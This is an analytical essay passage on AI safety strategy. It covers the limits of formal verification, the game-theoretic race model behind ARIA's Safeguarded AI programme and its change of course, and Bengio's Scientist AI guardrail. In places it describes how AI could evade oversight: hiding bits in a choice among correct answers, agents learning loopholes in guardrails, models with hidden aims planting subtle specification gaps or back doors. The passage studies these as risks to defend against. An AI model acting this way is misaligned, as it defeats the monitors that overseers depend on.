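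This is a good answer to the demand for a full simulation, but it has drawbacks. The post acknowledges that the test would also block some useful gene therapies. A sequence that codes for a toxin could still pass, so a general screening machine would need further models. Human behaviour presents a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible human actions and proving safety for each. If a self-driving car must allow for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, it may have to crawl along every busy street. A cautious model can make a guarantee more trustworthy, but at some point it restricts the system too much for the system to be worth buying.

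Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more ambitiously, that sufficiently accurate models must be possible. In the scenarios they fear most, an AI reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could not do without predicting the world well. That seems right, but an attacker can succeed with a much less accurate model than a defender needs. An attacker needs only one plan to work and can adjust it along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan that the specification forbids. The attacker's model can also be a neural network that no human could audit.

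Goldhaber and Omohundro put more weight on existing engineering knowledge. They want to translate the rules that mechanical, electrical and chemical engineers already use into formal models grounded in physics, which AI could then use to produce designs with proofs. This could work well for bridges and chips, but it helps less with the people around them. Omohundro agrees that AI systems and society are harder to verify than software, operating systems and chips.

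Another defence is designed for a model that will sometimes be wrong. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and switches to a cautious backup when the two diverge. One version, the black-box simplex architecture, pairs an advanced controller with a simple one. At each step, a program checks whether the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety if the advanced one continued a little longer. If not, the simple controller takes over. The proof then has to cover only the next few steps, and nobody needs to understand how the advanced controller works.

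A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* approves of monitoring but says it would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. That seems too harsh, since engineers who trust their calculations still install fuses. The larger limitation is that the method requires a safe state to return to. A self-driving car can pull over and a grid can disconnect part of its load, but an agent that has published someone's medical records has no such state.

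The two sides disagree less than their debate suggests. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for fields with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and calls it a poor fit for chatbots. AI may well make the approach suitable for more fields by drafting models and searching the scientific literature for evidence. But some of the missing knowledge isn't in the literature, and collecting it will take experiments that can go only as fast as the cells or people being studied respond.

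### What the proof rules out

The fourth cost is that a company using only systems with proofs has to do without all others, which currently include nearly all of the most capable AI. This would remain true even if models, specifications and proofs were all free.

Tools for verifying neural networks handle systems far smaller than large language models. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has a version with 405 billion, almost 3,000 times as many. The competition also tests narrow properties, typically that small changes to a picture's pixels cannot change the label the network gives it. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large to verify usefully.

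One reason is that errors in the bounds accumulate. For each number in the network, many verifiers calculate a range that must contain it. If x lies between 0 and 1, a simple verifier will calculate that x − x lies between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. In a large network, these overestimates can build up until the final range is too wide to rule anything out. Cleverer methods track how the numbers depend on each other, but they need more computation.

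Omohundro, replying to this point, suggests leaving the large network unverified. The network would have to write a program or a simple control policy for the task, with a proof that it is safe, and only that program or policy would act. Tegmark, in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, describes a toy case in which researchers extracted the method a network had learned for adding numbers, turned it into Python code and proved in Dafny that it works for all numbers.

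Addition has a neat algorithm, but many things people want from AI do not. People use neural networks to recognise faces and hold conversations because nobody has written a conventional program that does either as well. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software to be "uncompetitive" wherever machine learning is strongest. If he is right, a rule that only proved programs may act would exclude many of the tasks companies want agents for.

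A hostile AI could hide a message or a flaw in its choice among several correct answers. With 1,024 acceptable designs, it could transmit ten bits of information while still meeting the specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct, so that the AI could only give that answer or refuse. A looser version would cap the amount of information in the choice. A reader of the post asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet such a standard. The fraction may be small, because most engineering problems and almost all writing requests have many acceptable solutions.

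Better AI should find provable programs for more tasks. But unproved alternatives will also improve, so buyers may not see the gap between the two shrink. For example, a verified logistics planner that saves a company 10% stops being attractive once a rival's unverified agent saves 20%.

### Where a guarantee can compete

A company will choose a guarantee voluntarily if it costs less than the losses the company itself expects to avoid. Reuse greatly lowers the cost per customer. If a model, specification and proof cost £5 million and a thousand customers install the same system, each pays £5,000. An agent that does a different job every day might need a new specification and an addition to the world model each time, with no other customers to share the cost.

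| Application | What somebody has to model | What counts as safe | What can happen if the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access-control software | The programming language and possible inputs | Nobody gets in without permission | Engineers patch the software |
| Firewall | The network and possible traffic | No forbidden traffic gets through | Operators disconnect the network |
| Power-grid control | The grid's physics and its equipment | Voltage and frequency stay within limits | A backup controller takes over |
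| Open-ended agent | Software, people and institutions | Depends on the task and on whom one asks | The harm may be irreversible |

Software is the easiest case, since the environment that matters is mostly other software and engineers know its rules. AWS had commercial reasons to verify Cedar, because many customers depend on it and a single mistake could expose their data. Firewalls, which control what traffic may enter a network, have similar advantages. Even for software, a guarantee is partial, because verified login software will still admit a thief who has tricked an employee into handing over a password.

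Power grids are harder because they combine software with physical equipment and human demand. But engineers have modelled them for decades, and operators already pay a lot for reliability. Ammann estimates that the benefits in domains like this could reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year. An operator might therefore buy a certified controller even if an uncertified one ran the grid slightly more efficiently.

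For open-ended agents, the parts of a guarantee that take the most work are the ones where AI has reduced the work least. A company that waited for a guarantee would need a model of its customers and staff, and a definition of harm that covered whatever the agent might try, while a competitor could release an agent this month with ordinary testing.

Companies could instead verify an agent's surroundings, such as the software that limits which files it can open and which networks it can reach. This costs much less than verifying the agent, and it would prevent some serious accidents. It would also make unverified agents more attractive, because a business that trusts these limits may be willing to run a more powerful agent within them.

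## What did Safeguarded AI assume about rivals, and what became of the assumption?

A developer that waits for proofs while its rivals run unverified agents can fall badly behind, so it needs some reason to believe that they will wait too. David Dalrymple, the first director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, addressed this problem in the original programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), with a small game-theoretic model of why rivals might agree to wait. The model is simple enough to rebuild by hand, so readers can work out how much cooperation the plan needed from others. By 2026, ARIA no longer expected to get that cooperation in time.

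### The bargain proposed in 2024

Dalrymple's "most aspirational theory of change" begins with a worldwide scientific consensus on four points. Scientists would agree that developers can make progress while using frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, and that such systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AIs well enough to make the risk acceptable. They would also agree that reaching that stage would take less than 15 years, and that in the meantime the guaranteed systems would provide more than 5% of the value that unconstrained AI could have produced.

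Dalrymple argued that this consensus would enable a new cooperative *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Rivals could then agree to use superhuman AI only behind the gatekeeper until the defences were ready. After that, it would be safe to "unleash the full potential of superhuman AI agents".

The end state therefore depended on restraint, which the usefulness of guaranteed AI was meant to make bearable. In *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, a 2024 podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, Dalrymple similarly said that he thinks less about buying time than about stabilising an equilibrium in which everyone follows a safer strategy. He said that if people see 10% economic growth as an option, they won't agree to give it up entirely, but they might accept a plan that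 covers even 15% of the economy.

A chart in the thesis shows how far opinion would have to move. In a later edition, Dalrymple describes the "current perception" as 30 years of research for systems worth 3% as much as unconstrained AI. On those figures, players would not want an agreement even if everyone kept it. After a successful programme, people would expect 13 years and 6%, while the reality would be about 10 years and 17%. The game would be a stag hunt on either the expected or the real figures.

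### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting, whatever the other does. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example from the nuclear arms race. Building the weapons costs 1, and a country that gets them before its opponent can take 2 from it. If only one country builds, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both build, there is a standoff and each loses 1. Each country is better off building whether or not the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had.

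A stag hunt is more hopeful. Two hunters can catch a stag together, and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases a hare gets nothing. Each hunter's share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so neither has a reason to leave unless he doubts that the other will stay. According to the same post, the decision to *use* nuclear weapons has this structure under certain assumptions, because each side would rather that neither fired.

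In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty has to penalise cheating, because each party gains by cheating. In a stag hunt, it may be enough for the treaty to let each party see that the other is complying.

### What waiting costs

In Appendix B of the thesis, Dalrymple has two players choose between "safe design" and "mainstream" AI. For an initial period of T years, a player who chooses safe design uses superhuman AI only in systems with guarantees. A mainstream player accepts no such limit. Winning the race with a mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned has a value of 1, and an accident has a value of 0.

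A player who waits gives up some of AI's value. The share that remains is

α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

where α₀ is the share of mainstream value that guaranteed systems provide during the wait. The discount factor γ is how much a pound of value next year is worth today. Dalrymple based it on the US federal funds rate at the time, 5.33%, which makes γ equal to 1/1.0533, or about 0.949.

Over ten years, γ^T falls to 0.595. This means that 59.5% of the total discounted value of AI comes after the wait, and 40.5% comes during it. With α₀ at 16.9%,

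α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66

Guaranteed systems contribute only about 7 of those 66 percentage points. The rest comes from the years after the wait, when players may use AI freely. The length of the wait therefore matters much more in this model than how useful the guaranteed systems are. With Dalrymple's other parameters, the game is a stag hunt only if α is above about 0.505. A ten-year wait would meet this condition even if guaranteed systems provided no value, whereas a twenty-year wait would meet it only if they provided at least 23% of the value of unconstrained AI.

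The headline conditions of 15 years and 5% are slightly too generous. Together they give an α of 0.486, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If guaranteed systems provide 5% of the value, the wait can last only about 14 years.

### The four payoffs

In the model, Dalrymple puts the chance of an accident at 0.6% with safe design and 50% with mainstream AI. Each player has an even chance of winning the race if both make the same choice, but if they choose differently, the safe player has a 5% chance. The loser receives 10% as much as the winner if the winner built an aligned mainstream AI, and 99% as much if the winner used a safe design, because Dalrymple assumes that a safe winner would share.

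These assumptions give a player's expected payoff in each case:

- Both safe: 0.994 × (0.5 × 0.663 + 0.5 × 0.657) ≈ 0.66
- Safe against a mainstream rival: 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.08
- Mainstream against a safe rival: 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 ≈ 0.51
- Both mainstream: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.28

| Player's choice | If the rival chooses safe design | If the rival chooses mainstream |
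|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If its rival chooses safe design, a player gets 0.66 from safe design and 0.51 from mainstream AI, so it should choose safe design too. If its rival chooses mainstream AI, the player gets 0.08 from safe design and 0.28 from mainstream AI, so it should join the race. This is a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which both players choose safe design and another in which both race.

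These payoffs are for the point Dalrymple labels "Reality after a successful programme", so racing remains an equilibrium even if the research succeeds. Both players would be more than twice as well off if they both waited, but a player that stopped racing alone would lose most of its payoff. This is consistent with Dalrymple's claim, which was only that success would enable players to agree. But the players start out racing, and nothing in the model moves them to the equilibrium in which both wait.

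### How much trust it takes

Dalrymple's payoffs also determine how confident a player must be before it should wait, although he does not work this out. If q is the probability that the rival chooses safe design, waiting is the better choice when

0.66q + 0.08(1 − q) > 0.51q + 0.28(1 − q)

This requires q to be above about 57%. A player who has no idea what its rival will do, and puts the chance at 50%, should race, because it would lose 0.20 through misplaced trust but only 0.15 through misplaced suspicion.

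Players also act on their beliefs about the research, which may be more pessimistic than the truth. If they believed the figures that Dalrymple expected people to accept after a successful programme, 13 years and 6%, the payoff from waiting together would fall to about 0.53, barely more than the 0.50 from racing against a safe rival. With so little to gain, a player would need about 87% confidence in its rival before cooperating.

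The two-player model also leaves out most of a developer's competitors. Suppose a developer has four rivals who decide independently, and a single defector does as much damage as the mainstream player in the model. Each rival must then be about 87% likely to cooperate for there to be a 57% chance that all four do, because 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.57.

| What players believe about the guaranteed route | Confidence needed with one rival | Confidence needed in each of four rivals |
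|---|---|---|
| 10 years, 16.9% of the value | 57% | 87% |
| 13 years, 6% of the value | 87% | 96% |

The last column is rough because real rivals do not decide independently. Companies watch one another, so one company's decision to wait might make the others more willing to wait, and its decision to race might make them less willing. A government can also bind every company in its country with one law. Four American companies would then count as a single player, and each would need to trust that the law would be enforced rather than trust the intentions of three competitors. Foreign developers would still be separate players.

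A real agreement would also have to last ten years, whereas Dalrymple's players choose only once. If a rival has the same chance of quitting each year, that chance must be below about 5.5% for the rival to have a 57% chance of staying in for the decade. Those ten years would include at least two American presidential elections and probably several changes of leadership at the companies. The 5.5% limit is a rough estimate, and it is too strict in one way, because a rival that quits in the ninth year has less time to gain from it.

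### How dangerous players must think the race is

Dalrymple chose the 50% accident risk as the "minimally confident" figure rather than estimating it from evidence. It is the midpoint between 0% and 100%, so it is as close as possible to every view a person might hold. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a model, but developers will act on their own estimates.

With Dalrymple's other parameters unchanged, the game changes at two levels of believed risk. Below about 34%, a player gains more by racing against a safe rival than by waiting with it, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 93%, safe design is the best choice even if the rival races.

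| Believed accident risk of mainstream AI | Both safe | Safe against mainstream | Mainstream against safe | Both mainstream | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |
| 95% | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.03 | Safe design is always better |

In this model, a player should race even if they believe that mainstream AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, because the prize for winning is so large and waiting would lose them a third of it.

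The model also assumes that both players hold the same beliefs. If one instead believes the risk is 50% and the other believes it is 10%, the less worried player will race whatever its rival does. Once the more worried player realises this, it does better by racing too, with a payoff of 0.28 rather than 0.08. It then joins a race that it believes has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, even though it would willingly have kept an agreement. Evidence that convinces only one side of the danger therefore does little to prevent a race.

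Two players may agree about the danger without knowing that they agree. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Dalrymple said that each side must believe that the other takes the risk seriously and knows that its rival does too. A player that thinks its rival sees the situation as a prisoner's dilemma will expect the rival to surge ahead. He thought that the leaders of the frontier companies had this common knowledge in 2024, but that the full set of decision-makers in companies and governments did not.

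Patience could partly make up for a lack of fear about accidents. Dalrymple also shows how the game changes with accident risk at a discount rate of 1%, which gives the distant future much more weight. The lower threshold then falls from 34% to about 9%, and the confidence needed in a rival when the accident risk is 50% falls from 57% to about 32%. A government that sets policy for future generations could defend such a rate, as some already do for climate change. A company that has borrowed billions of pounds at market rates to build its data centres would find it much harder to defend.

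### Why the safe player is expected to lose

In the model, a developer that chooses safe design against a mainstream rival has only a 5% chance of winning, so it is very unlikely to bring the race to a safe end by building better products. With Dalrymple's other numbers unchanged, that chance would have to be about 37% before safe design became worthwhile against a mainstream rival, and neither player would then need an agreement.

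Dalrymple did hope that guaranteed systems would compete in particular markets. The programme intended to train a controller that outperformed uncertified ones, and to find an organisation that would use one in production. He wanted this to answer critics who thought that "the economy would only adopt mainstream AI instead". But a company can sell the best controller for a power grid and still lose the race to build the most capable general AI. He told the Future of Life Institute that only a minority of valuable work could be specified precisely enough for his approach, and that it would not produce "drop-in remote workers". A developer that gives up the rest of that work seems to have a low chance of winning the race.

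The assumption that a safe winner would share is less secure. Dalrymple assumes that when both players wait, the one who comes second gets 99% of what the winner gets. If that share were less than about half, racing would have a higher payoff than waiting, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. The agreement would therefore have to settle who owns the benefits of safe AI as well as how people may build it, because a proof certificate can show a rival that a system is safe but gives the rival no claim to the profits.

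### What another race model adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is a better-known model of the same problem. Any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams.

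Suppose everyone knows how capable everyone else is, and the leading team is ahead by Δ. The second team can win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. It would then get about s − Δ instead of s(1 − e), which is worthwhile if the leader's safety is greater than Δ/e. So the leader can afford to be only as safe as

s = Δ/e

or fully safe if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity is halved, its safety doubles to 0.6. If the enmity is 0.3 or less, it can afford to be fully safe.

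In Dalrymple's model, mainstream AI has the same accident risk however fierce the race. Armstrong and colleagues make the risk depend on the race, which seems more realistic, since a developer with a rival one week behind will probably test less than one with a year's lead. Extra teams also tend to reduce the lead. If the teams' capabilities are drawn at random from a uniform distribution, the best team leads the second best by an average of a third of the full range when there are two teams, but only a sixth when there are five. A two-player model with a fixed risk can therefore understate the danger of a crowded race, and so the value of an agreement.

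*Racing to the Precipice* also allows for partial success, whereas Dalrymple's players must choose between a guarantee and no guarantee. In the older model, any reduction in enmity can increase safety somewhat. For instance, companies that owned shares in one another might take more care even if none of them ever adopted a gatekeeper.

The two models differ on whether information reduces risk because their players learn different things. Armstrong and colleagues found that risk rises as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. It can be dangerous, for example, to know that a rival is only slightly ahead. In Dalrymple's stag hunt, it helps to know that a rival is keeping an agreement. If one player could visibly and irrevocably commit to safe design first, the other would do best to follow.

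An inspection system should therefore reveal whether a rival complies without revealing how capable its AI is. Dalrymple outlined one in the Future of Life Institute interview. Every advanced AI chip would come with a small secure processor that checks whether a computation follows the agreed rules and blocks it if not, without reporting the computation to anyone. Countries would still need to inspect chip factories, since the scheme works only if most of the world's frontier AI chips include the processor. He wanted engineers to start on the hardware before governments had agreed on any rules, because chips take a long time to develop.

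### How ARIA changed direction

In the 2024 thesis, a single organisation would develop the machine learning behind the gatekeeper. It would work in a secure environment, partly because Dalrymple thought success would make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents. A board with a public-interest mission would decide what to release. ARIA funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, and its June 2025 call invited bids for the main £18 million award.

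ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published in November 2025. He had told colleagues that they would more likely than not choose none of the teams, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer then asked why they shouldn't stop. The £18 million went to tools for modelling and verification instead.

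ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and supply chains, according to its programme page. Eight cybersecurity projects are receiving £22 million. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser.

In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had progressed faster than expected, and "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". She links the first to the £18 million and the second to a new focus on making society more resilient.

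Faster progress explains why ARIA no longer needed its own machine-learning organisation, but not why it would give up on an agreement. In Dalrymple's model, better AI could make cooperation easier by speeding up the research. If the wait fell from ten years to seven and nothing else changed, the confidence needed in a rival would fall from 57% to about 46%. Outside the model, rapid progress leaves diplomats less time and may make unconstrained AI more tempting. This might be why Ammann wrote "timely", but the remedies would still differ. If faster progress made a research plan obsolete, ARIA could change what it funded, but reallocating £18 million could not persuade other countries to adopt gatekeepers.

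The November interview mentions only the first reason, and ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged". The weaker prospects for consensus appear in the thesis six months later, but Ammann does not say what weakened them. Governments might have considered gatekeepers and rejected them, or might never have discussed the idea seriously.

ARIA's preparations for an agreement were modest. In the later edition of the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple proposed joint workshops, research visits, working groups and information exchanges, particularly with countries exempt from ATAS, the UK's security screening for foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. The exempt countries include the United States and the members of the European Union, but not China. The plan's end state depended on somebody negotiating a global agreement, though it would be unfair to expect a British research funder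 to do so.

### What companies chose to release

ARIA's programme page gives a third explanation, which concerns the cancelled round on physical systems. According to the page, progress in AI had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI has both beneficial and harmful uses. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a way to deploy such AI for particular jobs, with guarantees, as a safer alternative to a general-purpose chat service.

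Companies would have had much more reason to adopt that plan if they had withheld their most dangerous models from the public. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Dalrymple noted that under most companies' safety policies, the only response to a model that reached a critical level of danger was to stop. He proposed a more profitable option, in which companies would lock the model in a secure system, give it only problems whose answers a computer could verify, and sell the results. A company that had stopped would gain from this at once, but one that sells direct access to the model would be worse off under the same restrictions.

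ARIA presents this as a consequence of technical progress, but a powerful model becomes available only if its developer decides to release it and governments allow the release. The hypothesis was therefore an assumption about how rivals would behave. It may have mattered more to the programme than the assumption about a treaty, because the gatekeeper would have had willing customers even without a treaty.

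None of this refutes the model in Appendix B. Dalrymple predicted that cooperation would become possible after a successful programme had created a scientific consensus. ARIA changed course before the programme had succeeded or a consensus had formed, so the prediction remains untested. Continued racing is also one of the model's two equilibria. ARIA's experience is stronger evidence against the hope that the conditions for an agreement would be in place before one was needed.

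### Resilience without the wait

The plan included resilience from the beginning. In 2024, Dalrymple wanted guaranteed systems to strengthen society against rogue AIs, and the players in his plan would wait until those defences were strong enough. By 2026, the plan had kept the defences but dropped the wait. Defenders must now build while others continue to develop and use unconstrained agents, which is much harder. Even if ARIA's tools work, defenders may not be able to do enough under those conditions.

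The choice of first projects reflects the shorter schedule. In the November interview, Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections once used dedicated wires but now run over the internet. He told ARIA that the programme could make a difference sooner in information technology because results come faster there. A water company can install such a firewall without knowing what a laboratory on the other side of the world intends to do. The company still has to decide that the firewall is worth buying, but that decision doesn't depend on others cooperating, as it would in a stag hunt.

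Ammann expects working examples to slowly change what researchers, regulators and standards bodies believe is possible. The programme is also funding research on how one organisation can rely on another's proof, including ways to check a proof without exposing private information. Countries would need much the same methods if they ever agreed to use gatekeepers. But the programme ends in 2027, and its success no longer depends on such an agreement.

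The programme now depends on mainstream AI in a more practical way. It plans to have large numbers of AI agents write the models, specifications and proofs, but since the cancellation ARIA has had no specially governed organisation of its own to develop those agents. One of Ammann's open questions is whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". Even with a reliable proof checker, a model with hidden aims could draft a specification with a subtle gap, and a tired reviewer might approve it.

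## Does Scientist AI need other people's agents to be restrained?

ARIA could stop counting on an agreement because a water company can use a verified firewall whatever others do. Scientist AI depends more on other people's choices. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues attribute the race to build agents to profit, national security and people's habit of believing that their own work does good. They compare it with the Cuban Missile Crisis, when two governments risked nuclear war for a strategic advantage. They write that, from the viewpoint of game theory, "the only solution" is "global coordination".

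Scientist AI could serve as a research tool, a guardrail on other people's agents, or a way to design a safe superintelligence (an AI more capable than humans). Each use requires something different of everyone else.

### A tool for researchers

As a research tool, Scientist AI would weigh competing theories and suggest the experiments most likely to tell them apart, which people would then run. Bengio and colleagues measure the value of an experiment by its *information gain*, which is how much its result should reduce uncertainty about the theories. A predictor can calculate this without preferring any particular result. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one gives a 90% chance that a sample will turn blue while the other gives a 10% chance. The experiment would provide about 0.53 bits of information on average, out of the one bit needed to establish which theory is right. If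 both theories gave a 50% chance, it would provide none.

A laboratory could work this way without anyone else's cooperation. But its discoveries would mostly do nothing to stop an agent in another company's data centre, so somebody would have to restrain dangerous agents for as long as the research took. Bengio and colleagues hope that the benefits of Scientist AI could make an agreement easier to reach. Suppose, as a toy example, that agents alone are worth 100 to a country, Scientist AI alone is worth 60, and the two together are worth 110. The country would lose 100 by giving up agents before Scientist AI exists, but only 50 afterwards. That makes an agreement much easier to accept, but a country that breaks it still gains 50.

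### A guardrail that others must install

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would check each action an agent proposed. It would estimate the probability that the action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if that probability was too high. *AI Safety* (2026) treats this check as one part of a larger system, which also needs independent verification and operational controls. The agent's owner has to build that system, send every action through it and accept its refusals.

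Companies have some reason to want such a guardrail, as Bengio argued in an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. He said companies now use two kinds of monitor. A small neural network takes little compute, but a cleverer agent may find its weaknesses. A full language model is clever enough, but it may be no more honest than the agent, like a prison guard who takes bribes. Wiblin understood from Anthropic's documents that the company's Mythos model was being used to monitor itself, and he thought an independent judge would be useful even if it were much less intelligent.

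Wiblin estimated that building a guardrail as capable as the agent would double the computing cost, and Bengio called this roughly right. Bengio also suggested that a guardrail might need less computing power than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm. That could work for an agent with a narrow job. But when he launched LawZero, he insisted that the guardrail be at least as smart as the agent, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, and the 2025 paper includes the same requirement. If an agent writes software, trades shares and designs molecules, its guardrail has to understand all of those fields to predict the harm the agent might do.

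A guardrail that blocks harmless actions also interrupts useful work. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions to finish a job, and the guardrail wrongly blocks an average of one harmless action in every 1,000. About 63% of jobs will then have at least one false alarm. Bengio wants the system to reject an action when its estimate of the harm is unreliable, which is cautious but will produce more false alarms. He says that society should decide how much risk the threshold allows. Unless a law requires otherwise, though, the threshold will probably be set by someone at the company that runs the agent, which has a reason to allow more risk so that its agent is interrupted less often.

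Installing the guardrail and leaving it switched on might still not be enough. Bengio told Wiblin that the "completely adversarial case is hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect and an agent trained to get past one will eventually find a loophole. If training rewards an agent for finishing jobs and the guardrail stops it from finishing some of them, training will favour actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, even if the developer doesn't intend it. Developers would have to change how they train their agents, and an inspector who saw only the installed guardrail could not tell whether they had.

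Coverage also limits how much a better guardrail can achieve. The table uses illustrative figures for the share of total risk that comes from agents the guardrail covers and the share of those agents' would-be catastrophes that it stops.

| Share of the risk that comes from agents with the guardrail | Risk left if it stops 90% | Risk left if it stops 99% | Risk left if it stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
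| 50% | 55% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| 90% | 19% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 99% | 10.9% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

If a guardrail covers 90% of the risk and prevents 99% of what it covers, a tenfold improvement to 99.9% removes less than 1% of the original risk. Raising coverage to 99% instead removes almost 9%. The guardrail will probably cover a smaller share of the risk than of the market, since the developers who refuse it are likely to be among the least careful.

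### Reaching superintelligence first

Bengio and colleagues also want Scientist AI to help people find out whether a superintelligent agent can be safe and, if so, how to build one. They would not trust an ordinary agent with this research, because an agent with hidden aims might propose code with an undetectable back door. They want strong assurances at each step that the next one will not end in disaster.

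A safe superintelligence could defend humanity against a rogue one only if it arrived in time. Suppose the safe project takes eight years, and each year there is a 15% chance that somebody less careful builds a superintelligence. The safe project then has about a 27% chance of finishing first. Finishing in four years would raise that chance to 52%. If the project still took eight years but governments halved the annual risk from rivals, the chance would be 54%. In this example, slowing rivals helps about as much as doubling the speed of the safe project, but the 2025 paper contains a detailed plan only for the safe project.

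The research might also show that nobody can make a superintelligent agent safe. Bengio and colleagues write that people must not build such agents unless they first find a way to make them safe. If that proved impossible, restraint would have to be permanent, and there would be no safe superintelligence to defend people against anyone who broke the rules.

Given what the plan requires, the paper makes few demands of policymakers. Its conclusion expresses the hope that the paper will inspire researchers, developers and policymakers to favour general AI systems that are not full agents. An earlier passage calls for legislation, regulatory frameworks, legal incentives and international treaties, without specifying their contents. The paper doesn't specify who would check on developers or what should happen if a major power refused to join. Such omissions are normal in a computer science paper,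 but they mean the paper expresses a hope for "global coordination" without planning for it.

### From guardrail to agent

When Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, he argued that people could have AI's rewards without agents, as TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported. By April 2026, he was presenting a guardrail as the first product and a safe agent as the next step. He told Wiblin that the world was "demanding and building" agents, and that he could have communicated his plans better. The 2025 paper had already suggested, in part of a sentence, that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with guardrails, could be a starting point for safer general agents. But the version Bengio described to Wiblin would compete with the agents that leading companies sell.

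The new agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. LawZero describes separate, auditable code to handle the actions. Suppose action A has a 90% chance of finishing a task and action B has an 80% chance. The system is confident that B's risk of harm is below 0.05%, but it can only establish that A's is below 2%. If the limit on risk is 0.1%, the agent must choose B, which is ten percentage points less likely to succeed. An agent that often faced such choices would be noticeably worse at finishing tasks than one without a limit.

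To stop agents from learning to beat their guardrails, Bengio proposes using one neural network as both agent and guardrail. A developer training both could keep the agent away from actions where the harm estimates are unreliable. This protects only agents built to his design, so it does not cover an agent that a rival trained separately, even if the rival adds a guardrail afterwards.

### If safety cost nothing

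Bengio expects the safe agent to be at least as capable as ordinary ones. If he is right, the plan depends much less on governance. He argues that companies take excessive risks because they have no method that is both competitive and strongly assured to be safe. Most would adopt such a method for commercial reasons, and governments could require it without fearing that it would give other countries an advantage.

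The law would then have to deal mainly with people who refused a safer design even though they would lose nothing by using it. Bengio accepts that some would refuse. Somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to "fend for yourself". Stopping a few people like that is still hard, but it is a more familiar task than persuading every company and major power to give up something valuable.

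He gives several reasons to expect no loss. The design can use the same kinds of neural network and almost the same raw data as current models, so it would benefit from most improvements that other developers make. Only the training objective and the way the data are presented would change. He also expects the system to reason better, because it must break its arguments into statements whose probabilities are consistent with each other. And he thinks a system that learns causes will cope better with unfamiliar situations, because the laws of physics stay the same when other conditions change.

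Wiblin asked whether a system trained to predict would be incompetent at practical tasks, as earlier models were when they tried to navigate a web page. Bengio replied that it could learn from records of any agent's actions and their results, and that developers could retrain it as new records arrived. These records could come from agents that were already skilled, which partly answers Branwen's example of the robot arm that learns little from random movements. The ordinary agents that other people are running now would be a convenient source, so Scientist AI might learn its practical skills from the systems it is supposed to replace.

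Wiblin also doubted the claim because, he said, companies would already be investing in the design if it were really more capable. Bengio thought they did not yet understand it, partly because he had not published the mathematics. He added that companies are too absorbed in small improvements to their current method to give another one much attention. That is plausible, but it means a design can have a safety tax even if it performs just as well. A leading company that moves a fifth of its staff to the new method will fall behind if the method fails. Now that LawZero has published the theory, companies' reactions should be better evidence of whether they find it convincing.

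### Arriving too late

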